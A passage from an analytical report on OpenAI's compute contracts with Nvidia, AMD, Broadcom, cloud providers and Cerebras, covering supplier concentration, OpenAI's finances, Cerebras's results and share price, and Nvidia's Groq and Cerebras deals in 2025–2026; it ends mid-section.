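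In the August article, Friar also wrote that "credible choice" among providers and hardware helps OpenAI "maintain pricing discipline". She did not name Nvidia, the supplier whose prices matter most to OpenAI.

### The main commitments in late 2026

Adding up OpenAI's announcements would count some machines twice. Nvidia sells chips, while Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, run data centers that use them. OpenAI confirmed in February that Nvidia systems were already running at all three. A gigawatt in an Nvidia agreement may therefore be the same gigawatt that OpenAI pays Oracle to operate. The table shows what each company supplies, so that readers can add up chip agreements and cloud contracts separately.

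| Supplier | Size and dates | How firm | Main use | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | 10 GW planned in September 2025; first GW due in late 2026 | Letter of intent in 2025; later terms unpublished | Training and inference | In February 2026, OpenAI specified 3 GW for inference and 2 GW for training |
| AMD (chips) | Up to 6 GW, agreed in October 2025 | In stages; cancellation terms unpublished | Mostly inference | A cloud company agreed in November 2026 to supply 457 MW |
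| Broadcom (OpenAI's own chip) | 10 GW, announced in October 2025, for installation by the end of 2029 | Cancellation terms unpublished | Inference | Working chip in June 2026, first test results in August |
| Microsoft (cloud) | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | Cancellation terms unpublished | Training and inference | Due to host OpenAI's own chip |
| Oracle (cloud) | About $300 billion over roughly five years, for 4.5 GW | Cancellation terms unpublished | Training and inference, mainly on Nvidia chips | Nvidia systems now running |
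| Amazon (cloud and chips) | About $138 billion | Cancellation terms unpublished | Training and inference on Nvidia's and Amazon's chips | Began at $38 billion in November 2025; $100 billion added in February 2026 |
| CoreWeave (cloud) | About $22 billion, agreed in 2025 | OpenAI can cancel part | Training and inference on Nvidia chips | Began at about $12 billion |
| Cerebras (cloud and chips) | 750 MW for more than $20 billion, for delivery from 2026 to 2028 | Take-or-pay after delivery; OpenAI can cancel part | Fast inference | Reported price doubled, quantity did not change |

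OpenAI is private and does not publish its contracts, so most of the terms come from its suppliers. AIStockWire (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion*, counted $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI contracts. The five cloud contracts in the table add up to almost exactly that amount, so the tally apparently leaves out the chip agreements and avoids counting the same machines twice.

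The documents for $688 billion of the total do not show whether OpenAI can cancel those contracts. The other $42.4 billion, with CoreWeave and Cerebras, is partly cancellable. Cerebras's contract is one of the few whose terms outsiders can check, and it is hard to tell whether the larger ones are harder to cancel.

Of OpenAI's supplier agreements, Nvidia's has changed the most. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the planned investment became a much smaller purchase of OpenAI shares. OpenAI did not say whether the 5 gigawatts it specified in February were the first half of the original 10 gigawatts or replaced them.

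The AMD agreement shows how chip and cloud deals overlap. According to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD's MI455X GPUs over six years. If that capacity counts toward the 6 gigawatts in AMD's agreement, it makes up about 8% of the total.

### Cerebras's share of the total

OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI*, a newsletter article by Parekh (2026). Cerebras's 750 megawatts would be 2.5% of that. The share would be higher in 2028, when Cerebras is due to finish its deliveries. If OpenAI's capacity grows by the same percentage each year, from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 30 in 2030, it will reach about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and Cerebras's share would be about 7.5%.

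| Compared with | Total | Cerebras's share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity in mid-2026 (estimate) | 2.5 GW | 1–3% |
| OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2028 (estimate) | 10 GW | 7.5% |
| OpenAI's target for 2030 | 30 GW | 2.5% |
| Planned chips from Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras | 26.75 GW | 2.8% |
| Signed cloud contracts, by value | $730 billion | 2.7% |

The first row uses the earlier estimate that Cerebras had 24 to 77 megawatts running in mid-2026. The fourth row leaves out Amazon's own chips, so the true share is slightly lower. If OpenAI also bought the optional 1.25 gigawatts, Cerebras would supply 2 gigawatts, or 6.7% of the 2030 target.

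Cerebras's capacity is also fairly cheap per megawatt. OpenAI's contract with Oracle, $300 billion for 4.5 gigawatts over five years, works out at $13.3 million per megawatt per year. OpenAI pays Cerebras $6.7 million, plus perhaps $2.4 million for rent and electricity at the $200 per kilowatt per month assumed earlier. The total of $9.1 million is about a third less than Oracle's price. But a megawatt of wafers may produce far fewer tokens than a megawatt of GPUs running large batches, so OpenAI may still pay a high price per token for the extra speed.

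These shares are too small for Cerebras to make OpenAI much less dependent on its largest suppliers. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the suppliers' shares. Dividing 1 by the result gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration:

effective number of suppliers = 1 ÷ (sum of squared shares)

The effective number of suppliers is 2.9 for the 26 gigawatts planned with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and 3.0 when Cerebras is added. For installed machines, it was much closer to one in 2026, because OpenAI still ran most of its work on Nvidia's chips.

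### OpenAI's own chip

Broadcom and OpenAI are developing Jalapeño, an inference-only chip that OpenAI unveiled on June 24, 2026. The companies took nine months to get from the first design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI plans to install the chip with Microsoft and other data-center partners from the end of 2026, according to *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026).

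In August, OpenAI published tests comparing its Jalapeño chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Jalapeño produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

Jalapeño's advantage was largest in the kind of work OpenAI bought Cerebras's machines for. OpenAI reported that Jalapeño produced 8.6 to 104 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GB300 at the shortest interval between tokens that the GB300 had previously reached. GPUs are very inefficient at that setting because they have to run tiny batches, so even a moderately better design can be many times more efficient.

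OpenAI ran these tests itself and did not include Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems. When the GB300 used multi-token prediction, a way of generating several tokens per step, Jalapeño's lead in peak efficiency fell to about 1.5 times. The published tests compared Jalapeño only with Nvidia's machines, so it is unclear whether it can match the speed of a Cerebras wafer.

OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeño, may not need to match Cerebras's speed. Estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that a customer who already gets several hundred tokens per second would save only a few minutes on an hour-long task by using a faster system. If Jalapeño offers most of Cerebras's speed at a lower cost per token, OpenAI could move much of its fast service to Jalapeño and keep Cerebras for the most urgent work.

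The contracted 750 megawatts are fairly safe from this competition, since OpenAI has to pay for each tranche once Cerebras delivers it. The optional 1.25 gigawatts are less safe, because OpenAI will probably know how well Jalapeño performs in daily use by the time it has to decide on them.

Manufacturing and software could delay the new chip's rollout. Each Jalapeño needs about 1.18 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so it would take around 850,000 chips to use 1 gigawatt. Tom's Hardware also notes that the software for a custom chip takes years to mature. Google started developing its own AI chips in 2013, Amazon released its first in 2018, and Microsoft began its program around 2019. OpenAI has far less experience, though its AI models can now help write the software.

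### Which work can move between chips

Having several suppliers protects OpenAI from a shortage only if it can move work between them. This is hardest for training the largest models, because many thousands of processors have to exchange results constantly and engineers adapt the software closely to one kind of chip and network. Jalapeño cannot train models, and OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras covers inference. Nvidia therefore remains the main supplier for training, with 2 gigawatts of Vera Rubin systems set aside for that purpose, although Amazon and AMD also sell chips that can do it.

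Inference is easier to move between different suppliers' chips because each request is largely independent of the others, and customers receive the same kind of output whichever chip produced it. OpenAI can send one request to an Nvidia system and the next to an AMD system, as long as both have a working copy of the model. A long conversation is harder to move, since the new system needs the conversation's KV cache or has to process the whole text again.

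To prepare a model for another kind of chip, engineers have to:

1. convert the weights to a number format that the chip handles well, and check that the model remains accurate;
2. divide the model among the chips according to their memory and connections;
3. write or adapt the small programs that carry out each calculation;
4. compare the results with the original model's and adjust the system under real traffic.

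They repeat much of this work for every new model, especially if its design has changed. Neither OpenAI nor Cerebras has published the cost, but nearly five weeks passed between Cerebras's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and the preview, which gives some idea of the delay. If OpenAI releases a new leading model every three months and each takes five weeks to adapt, Cerebras's machines can offer the newest model only about 60% of the time.

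Small suppliers are at a further disadvantage because adapting a model costs about the same for a few machines as for thousands. If the work takes 50 engineers who each cost $1 million a year, their cost equals about 15% of the fees OpenAI pays Cerebras when 50 megawatts are in operation, but 1% when 750 megawatts are. The effort should therefore become easier to justify as Cerebras delivers more capacity.

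OpenAI has few alternatives to Cerebras for work that needs very fast answers. If Cerebras failed, OpenAI could move that work to the fast GPU services, which run at about eight times the ordinary speed, or later to Jalapeño. Customers would wait longer, but most would probably still find the service useful. If OpenAI had more Cerebras capacity than its fast requests needed, it could use the spare machines for ordinary requests, but they would produce fewer tokens per megawatt than GPUs. The Cerebras capacity is therefore less flexible than its share of the total suggests.

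### Bargaining power over Nvidia

OpenAI can get a lower price from Nvidia by threatening to buy elsewhere only if the other chips run its models well and are available in large numbers at a similar cost. AMD's GPUs come closest to meeting these conditions, and Jalapeño may do so for inference once OpenAI has enough of the chips. Cerebras is too small, since its 750 megawatts equal only a quarter of the inference capacity OpenAI has set aside on Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

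Cerebras can still put pressure on Nvidia in the market for fast inference. OpenAI began selling its fastest service on Nvidia's GPUs about two months after it first offered a leading model on Cerebras. The timing is consistent with competition pushing Nvidia and OpenAI's engineers to make GPUs faster, but better software and newer GPUs might have done the same without Cerebras.

The fast GPU service also strengthened OpenAI's bargaining position with Cerebras. OpenAI can't use it to lower the price of capacity already ordered, but can use it as leverage in talks about the option or changes to the schedule.

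A stronger reason to doubt OpenAI's leverage over Nvidia is that Nvidia helps finance OpenAI. Besides buying $30 billion of OpenAI shares, Nvidia has agreed to guarantee some of the financing for OpenAI's data centers. Lenders are more willing to lend because Nvidia would cover the guaranteed debt if the borrower could not pay. In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies were discussing a guarantee for a 10-gigawatt site in Ohio and a further $350 billion in financing for chips.

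In August, Nvidia agreed to a smaller guarantee of up to $105 billion. It had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), and its exposure will grow only as builders complete the projects. But OpenAI needs its main supplier's credit to build data centers, which weakens its ability to move a large share of its orders elsewhere. Nvidia also has much to lose, because it will have to pay part of the debt if OpenAI's projects fail.

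No public figures show what OpenAI pays Nvidia per chip, so outsiders cannot tell whether having more suppliers has lowered the price.

### Risks the suppliers share

Having many suppliers helps when one of them has its own problem, such as a faulty chip or a construction delay, but much less when the same event affects all of them.

Every chip supplier in the table depends on TSMC, which makes Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Cerebras's wafers and advanced chips for Broadcom. Most of TSMC's production is in Taiwan. Cerebras's design avoids some shortages, but an earthquake or blockade that closed TSMC's factories would stop deliveries from all of these suppliers.

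All the suppliers also need electricity and suitable buildings. Cerebras competes for sites with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, which are much larger and can more easily offer landlords financial security. Giving Cerebras the job of finding data centers added another company searching on OpenAI's behalf but did not increase the amount of power available.

OpenAI's finances are a third shared risk, in this case for its suppliers. On October 8, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was lower than many investors had thought. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5% each, and Nvidia's 3% (Cape Fear Advisors, *Adding It Up*, 2026).

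The reaction was stronger in December, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. On December 4, Cerebras's shares fell almost 18% and Oracle's more than 9% (Prior, 2026, *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras*). CoreWeave's fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, but Nvidia was also under pressure after a Senate hearing with its chief executive (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

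These movements matter for OpenAI's supply as well as for shareholders, because Oracle, CoreWeave and Cerebras need outside money to build what OpenAI has ordered. If investors doubt that OpenAI can pay, raising that money may become harder for all three at the same time. Prior cites an estimate by the rating agency S&P that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue. Oracle's total has since grown to $664 billion.

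### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI's spending plans grew during 2026. In February, it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. By July, the figure was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a company presentation that month put computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion, but cautions that this figure may include more kinds of spending than the $600 billion one.

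The presentation also forecast $840 billion in total revenue through 2030, according to 中财网's *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), a Chinese summary. OpenAI thus expected computing and infrastructure alone to cost slightly more than its total revenue. It projected spending $278 billion more cash than it brought in between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion it had projected in May, even though the spending plan had grown. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction, so the cost does not all appear in OpenAI's own cash flow at once.

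The latest results were mixed. Revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, about 50% more than in the second, but the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, gives OpenAI's forecasts as follows:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35 billion | $105 billion |
| Cash used beyond what it brings in | $45 billion | $40 billion |

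OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Two days after that report, the Wall Street Journal wrote that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal target, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The Journal's anonymous sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November.

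*OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI bases its annualized revenue on active subscriptions and a forecast of customers' usage. OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic includes, so the two companies' figures are hard to compare. That difference cannot explain the lack of growth if OpenAI calculated both of its own figures the same way.

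The forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027 now looks ambitious. Annualized revenue of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month. Starting from there, OpenAI would have to increase its monthly revenue by about 11% every month of 2027 to meet the forecast. Its revenue grew about 14% a month between the second and third quarters, but hardly at all in October and November.

OpenAI replied that its business was growing rapidly and diversifying. It said annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, advertising was "scaling rapidly", and it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. ChatGPT also passed 100 million paying users, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). These points support the case for long-term growth, but the business revenue figure covers the quarter before the slowdown, and advertising brings in only about 6% of total revenue, or $3 billion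 a year at its recent rate.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The following table assumes that all of this is cash OpenAI can spend, that it raises no more money, and that its 2027 costs stay as planned whatever its revenue.

| Revenue in 2027 | Cash used in 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, as forecast | $40 billion | $90 billion |
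| $84 billion, 20% below forecast | $61 billion | $69 billion |
| $50 billion, no growth from November 2026 | $95 billion | $35 billion |

On these assumptions, OpenAI could pay its bills through 2027 even without growth. The following years are less certain, because its July projection, combined with its latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027, implies that it will use about $193 billion of cash from 2028 to 2030. Even if 2027 revenue meets the forecast, OpenAI would need roughly another $100 billion from investors or lenders.

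Raising that money has become harder. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by November 6, 虎嗅网 reports. It gave investors more time to decide. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to Dina. A stock-market listing planned for 2027 could bring in much more, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. But two investors expected that OpenAI might have to accept less than the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking.

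OpenAI's payments to Cerebras are small compared with its total spending. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to earn about $3.7 billion from all its contracts by the end of 2027. OpenAI's forecasts imply that it will spend about $145 billion in 2027 alone, and its loan to Cerebras covers some of the early bills. A cash shortage at OpenAI is therefore unlikely to stop these payments before 2028.

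Cerebras is more exposed after that, when it expects to earn 85% of its contracted revenue. With all 750 megawatts running, OpenAI would owe about $5 billion a year in fees, and perhaps $1.8 billion more for rent and electricity. That would still be a modest part of OpenAI's spending, but by then Cerebras would have built most of the machines and signed ten-year leases.

If OpenAI had to save money, it would probably start by cutting capacity it has not firmly ordered, including Cerebras's optional 1.25 gigawatts. Friar wrote in January that OpenAI commits money in stages "against real demand signals", and the smaller investment from Nvidia shows that its largest plans can shrink. If OpenAI had more capacity than its customers needed, it could also become stricter about delivery dates, because a late tranche would let it reduce the order.

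## Cerebras as a challenger to Nvidia

OpenAI's order gave Cerebras one of the largest buyers of AI computing as a customer. A serious challenger to Nvidia would also need a noticeable share of sales, customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia's chips, better performance on work that people pay for, and enough other buyers to survive losing its largest customer.

At the end of 2025, Cerebras passed only the performance test, and only for some models. A year later, its sales were growing quickly from a very small base, and several large cloud companies had signed up. But its lead in speed had narrowed, and it relied on OpenAI for most of its contracted revenue.

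### Sales beside Nvidia's

The table compares Cerebras's revenue, from its prospectus, with the data-center revenue in Nvidia's annual results. Nvidia's financial years end in late January, so its figures run about four weeks past each calendar year.

| Year | Cerebras revenue | Nvidia data-center revenue | Cerebras as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | $15.0 billion | 0.16% |
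| 2023 | $78.7 million | $47.5 billion | 0.17% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | $115.2 billion | 0.25% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | $193.7 billion | 0.26% |

Cerebras grew faster over these years, about 21-fold against Nvidia's 13-fold. But Nvidia's data-center business took in slightly more on an average day of its latest year than Cerebras did in all of 2025.

Cerebras reported a profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but this came from a one-time accounting gain of $363.3 million on a contract to sell its own shares. Excluding that gain and stock-based pay, it lost $75.7 million, more than three times its 2024 loss on the same measure.

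Cerebras forecasts core revenue of about $950 million for 2026, equal to 0.5% of Nvidia's 2025 sales.

The OpenAI contract will add little to Cerebras's share of the market. Cerebras's prospectus cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the combined market for AI training hardware and the inference Cerebras could serve will grow from $251 billion in 2025 to $672 billion in 2029. OpenAI's fees for the full 750 megawatts, about $5 billion a year, are almost ten times Cerebras's 2025 revenue but less than 1% of the market estimated for 2029.

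### Customers won from Nvidia

Before the agreement, Cerebras had won a few well-known customers, such as Mistral, Perplexity and Meta, but all its customers outside Abu Dhabi together accounted for only about $71 million of its revenue in 2025.

OpenAI is a much bigger win for Cerebras, because OpenAI could have spent the same money on more GPUs. But OpenAI also kept ordering gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Cerebras won part of OpenAI's new spending but did not replace Nvidia in its existing work.

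Amazon's cloud division, AWS, signed a binding term sheet in March 2026 to put Cerebras machines in its own data centers. It was the first of the largest cloud companies to do so. The arrangement suits Cerebras because AWS already has the buildings and the customers, who can buy fast inference without negotiating a separate contract.

According to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*, Oracle followed in October with a plan to offer Cerebras inference through its cloud in 2027, but the companies did not disclose how much equipment this would involve. In November, Cerebras announced a cloud agreement with Microsoft. Feldman expected revenue from it to begin in the first quarter of 2027.

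The size of these deals is uncertain. Wheatley reports that Cerebras's contracted future revenue rose from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of September, too little to settle concerns that the new contracts were small. We can estimate the value of all contracts Cerebras added in the first nine months of 2026:

new contracts ≈ increase in contracted revenue + revenue earned = $1.4 billion + $0.6 billion = $2 billion

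This is probably a little high, because the contracted total excludes customers who pay as they go. Even $2 billion is only a tenth of OpenAI's order. However, Feldman said in mid-November that Cerebras had signed the Microsoft agreement a month earlier, so the September total should not include it. The year-end figure will be a better guide to what the cloud companies have committed.

AMD is both an investor in Cerebras and a supplier to it. In February 2026, it took part in a $1 billion funding round, led by Tiger Global, that valued Cerebras at $23 billion. Five months later, Cerebras agreed to install AMD's GPUs for prefill. The agreement gives AMD a buyer for its racks and a place in the market for very fast inference, where its own GPUs are weak, and it lets Cerebras get more output from each wafer.

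Amazon has a similar interest in promoting Trainium. Until December, then, Cerebras's main hardware partners were two companies trying to take business from Nvidia.

### The performance test

Cerebras had a clear speed advantage on open-weight models before the agreement, and in August 2026 it extended that advantage to a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. By October, OpenAI's fast GPU service had probably narrowed the gap, leaving Cerebras less than twice as fast.

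In June, Kansal wrote in *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* that it was still unclear whether the wafer design would remain efficient as models grew. The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol did not settle the question, because neither company published the number of wafers or the cost per token.

Nvidia's GPUs also do a wider range of work. Cerebras advertises training speeds more than ten times those of GPU systems of the same generation, but OpenAI bought Cerebras capacity only for inference. A company that wants one kind of chip for training, cheap bulk inference and fast replies still has good reason to choose Nvidia.

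### One dominant customer after another

Before Cerebras depended on OpenAI, it got most of its revenue from customers in Abu Dhabi. G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024. Its share fell to 24% in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), in the same city, accounted for another 62%. Together they supplied 86%, so Cerebras's revenue was about as concentrated as before.

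G42's purchases fell from about $247 million to $122 million, while MBZUAI's totaled $316 million. Without the university's orders, Cerebras's revenue would have shrunk. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* called the growth fragile because it came from a few large projects rather than many repeat customers.

OpenAI's contract, worth more than $20 billion, makes up over 80% of the $24.6 billion in future revenue that Cerebras had under contract at the end of 2025. By that measure, Cerebras has replaced an earlier dependence with dependence on a single buyer.

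The revenue Cerebras earned changed more slowly. OpenAI supplied only about 9% of it in the first quarter of 2026. Most hardware sales that year were probably to earlier customers, since Cerebras was delivering hardware on which they had paid deposits.

The new dependence has some advantages. Cerebras can serve OpenAI from North American data centers, while shipments to Abu Dhabi may need an export license. OpenAI also pays over several years for capacity it has ordered, so revenue should be steadier than from occasional supercomputer sales. In April, TechInsights' *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) judged that Cerebras had addressed neither customer concentration nor geopolitical risk. That was fair on concentration but too harsh on geopolitics, because most of the contracted revenue now comes from an American company.

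In other ways, OpenAI is a riskier customer than G42 or MBZUAI. It needs outside money to meet its spending plans, is developing its own inference chip, and can cancel capacity that arrives too late. Its contract also restricts Cerebras from selling to some of the companies that could replace it as customers.

If OpenAI left, Cerebras would keep at most about $6 billion of its September total, a little over six times its expected 2026 revenue. It could survive on that for some years, but it would also have long leases on data centers it had planned to fill with OpenAI's machines.

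### Results through the third quarter of 2026

Cerebras's cloud business grew quickly in 2026, but its margins fell as it opened new data centers. The table combines figures from the company's reports with labeled estimates.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth-quarter forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, standard accounting | $193 million | $180 million | $211 million | — |
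| Core revenue | $191 million | $210 million | $231 million | $310–330 million |
| Gross margin, standard accounting | 45% | 14% | 20% | — |
| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | 34–38% (estimate) | — |
| Core operating margin | −2% (estimate) | −16% | −14% | close to zero |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product. Operating margin also subtracts research, sales and administration.

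Cerebras lost $450.5 million in the second quarter under standard accounting. About $377 million of its costs were stock-based pay, much of which it had to record because employees' shares vested when the company went public. The loss is therefore a poor measure of how profitable its machines are.

第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a Chinese business report, gave Cerebras's third-quarter margin as 20%, far below the 35.7% that analysts expected, but did not name the measure. The other published figures show that it was the standard gross margin. Taking 20% of the $210.8 million in revenue and subtracting operating expenses of $266.2 million gives a loss of $224 million. Adding back $155.1 million of stock-based pay and $36.4 million of warrant costs reduces the loss to about $32.5 million, or 14% of core revenue, which matches the core operating margin.

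The analysts' figure was probably a core margin, in which case the shortfall was much smaller than it appeared, or there was none. Cerebras had forecast a core gross margin of 38 to 40%, and the estimate in the table suggests the actual margin was at the bottom of that range or slightly below.

证券时报's *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), another Chinese report, describes the quarter as a return to profit, with core net income of $29.8 million. But Cerebras's operations lost about $32.5 million on the same basis. The difference of roughly $62 million most likely came from interest on the money Cerebras had raised from investors.

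Cerebras has tended to exceed its own forecasts. It predicted core revenue of about $194 million for the second quarter and $214 to $216 million for the third, and beat both by about 7 to 8%. It also raised its full-year 2026 forecast twice, from $855–865 million in June to $940–960 million in November.

The revenue target for 2027 is about $2.85 billion, three times the 2026 figure, which would bring the two-year total to $3.8 billion. At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to earn about $3.7 billion over the same period from contracts it had already signed. Reaching the target therefore depends mainly on delivering existing orders on time.

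Cerebras was already behind on its most important commitment. 新浪财经 (2026), a Chinese financial news service, reported on November 13 that Feldman said the first OpenAI capacity was late because of delays in data-center contracts. Cerebras still kept its 2027 target. It may be able to catch up, but each month of delay postpones revenue.

### The stock-market listing and the share price

Investors in the February funding round paid $89.02 a share. On May 13, Cerebras priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $185 a share, more than twice as much. It sold 30 million shares, and the banks running the sale took up an option on another 4.5 million. The offering raised $6.4 billion before fees, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*.

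At $185 a share, Cerebras was worth about $42 billion. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day and reached a high that they had not passed by mid-November.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February | $89 | Private funding round closes |
| May 13 | $185 | IPO price |
| May 14 | about $390 | Record high on first trading day |
| June 24 | below $185 | First results as a public company |
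| November 6 | about $90 | Close shortly before third-quarter results |
| November 11 | about $102 | Close, 45% below the IPO price |
| November 30 | about $100 | Close, 46% below the IPO price |
| December 1 | $126 during the morning | Nvidia collaboration announced |

Most of the approximate prices come from percentages in news reports. For example, EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) puts the November 11 close 74% below the record, which implies a high of roughly $390.

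Cerebras shares first fell below their IPO price on June 24, when they were down 19% for the day, according to 东方财富网's *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026). Investors were reacting to the shortage of data-center space and its effect on margins.

In August, the shares fell nearly 20% further after the second-quarter results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations*. Cerebras had beaten its own forecasts for revenue and margins, but its hardware sales had fallen and it had made a large loss under standard accounting.

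In October, Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week, to below their IPO price, after OpenAI chose Nvidia's GPUs for GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast. The reaction makes sense because much of Cerebras's future revenue depends on OpenAI, although the choice did not change the existing contract.

AI shares in general were also falling. Nvidia's closed on November 11 about 29% below their October peak, so Cerebras's own troubles explain only part of the fall in its share price. Cerebras's shares rose by more than 17% in late trading after its third-quarter results on November 12, but were back at about $100 by the end of the month.

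By then, investors who bought at the IPO price had lost almost half their money, while those from the February round were still up about 12%. Cerebras had lost nearly all the value it gained in May and was worth around $24 billion, close to its February valuation.

### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia moved to strengthen its position in fast inference before OpenAI announced the Cerebras agreement. On December 24, 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its inference technology. Like Cerebras, Groq makes chips with large amounts of built-in SRAM. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. The license was non-exclusive, and Groq continued as a separate company with its own cloud service.

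CNBC reported that Nvidia paid about $20 billion for the technology and staff of its competitor Groq, nearly three times the valuation investors had given Groq in September. The price was almost as high as the valuation investors gave Cerebras two months later. This is strong evidence that Nvidia saw a gap in its products, since it is unlikely to have spent that much if it expected GPUs alone to win the market for very fast replies.

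Nvidia's deal came in the same month that OpenAI signed with Cerebras. Nvidia must have negotiated it before the OpenAI agreement was announced in January, so it was not a reaction to that news. Nvidia could already see from Groq's and Cerebras's existing services that some customers wanted faster output than GPUs usually gave them.

In March 2026, Nvidia introduced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 Groq processors, and planned to start selling it in the second half of the year. The rack has 128 GB of SRAM and about 40 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Cerebras's CS-4 rack has almost the same amount of memory, 132 GB, and more than three times the bandwidth.

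Nvidia designed the LPX to work alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs during decode. For each token, the GPUs do the calculations that use the KV cache, and the Groq chips apply most of the model's other weights. The cache can therefore stay in the GPUs' large memory, which avoids one of the wafer's main problems. But the two kinds of chip have to exchange data at every layer, while a wafer can run many layers without sending data off the chip.

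Cerebras therefore competes with two Nvidia products in the market for fast inference, GPUs running small batches and the LPX. Nvidia already supplies most of the likely customers.

### The December collaboration

On December 1, 2026, Nvidia also became Cerebras's partner in a multiyear collaboration that uses Nvidia GPUs for prefill and Cerebras wafers for decode. Nvidia said the collaboration targets the "premium range" of the inference market.

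The companies did not disclose financial terms, so it is unknown whether Nvidia promised to buy or sell a minimum number of Cerebras systems, or whether either company pays the other for technology.

Cerebras gains access to customers who already own Nvidia GPUs. They can justify adding wafers to an existing fleet more easily than buying a separate system from a young supplier. If Nvidia's GPUs raise each wafer's output as much as AMD's did in November's test, the cost of fast tokens will fall considerably.

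In return, Cerebras gives up part of the sale to Nvidia. If the GPUs use a fifth of the power, as in the earlier example, and a GB300 rack draws about 135 kilowatts, each megawatt would run 32 CS-3 systems and one and a half GB300 racks. Each rack costs about as much as five CS-3s, according to Xie and colleagues' comparison, so Nvidia would receive nearly a fifth of the hardware spending. When the system runs in Cerebras's own cloud, Cerebras has to buy those racks from Nvidia.

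Nvidia mainly gains the chance to sell GPUs to customers who choose Cerebras. Before December, a customer who wanted a combined system had to use AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium to process the prompts. The system also runs on Dynamo, which could keep customers using Nvidia's software even when another company's chip generates the answer.

The collaboration also protects Nvidia if the Groq products sell poorly or arrive late, but the extra revenue would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Nvidia's shares rose around 3% on the day, according to a CNBC report cited in Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). That increase in Nvidia's market value exceeds Cerebras's entire market value, so the deal can't account for most of it.

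Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026) reports that Cerebras's shares rose by about 26% that day, adding more than $6 billion to the company's value. Three days later, they fell almost 18% on news of OpenAI's slowing revenue, a drop large enough to cancel nearly all of a 26% gain. Prior concluded that the OpenAI relationship was moving the shares more than any technology partnership, and the two price changes support this.

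### Rival, supplier or both

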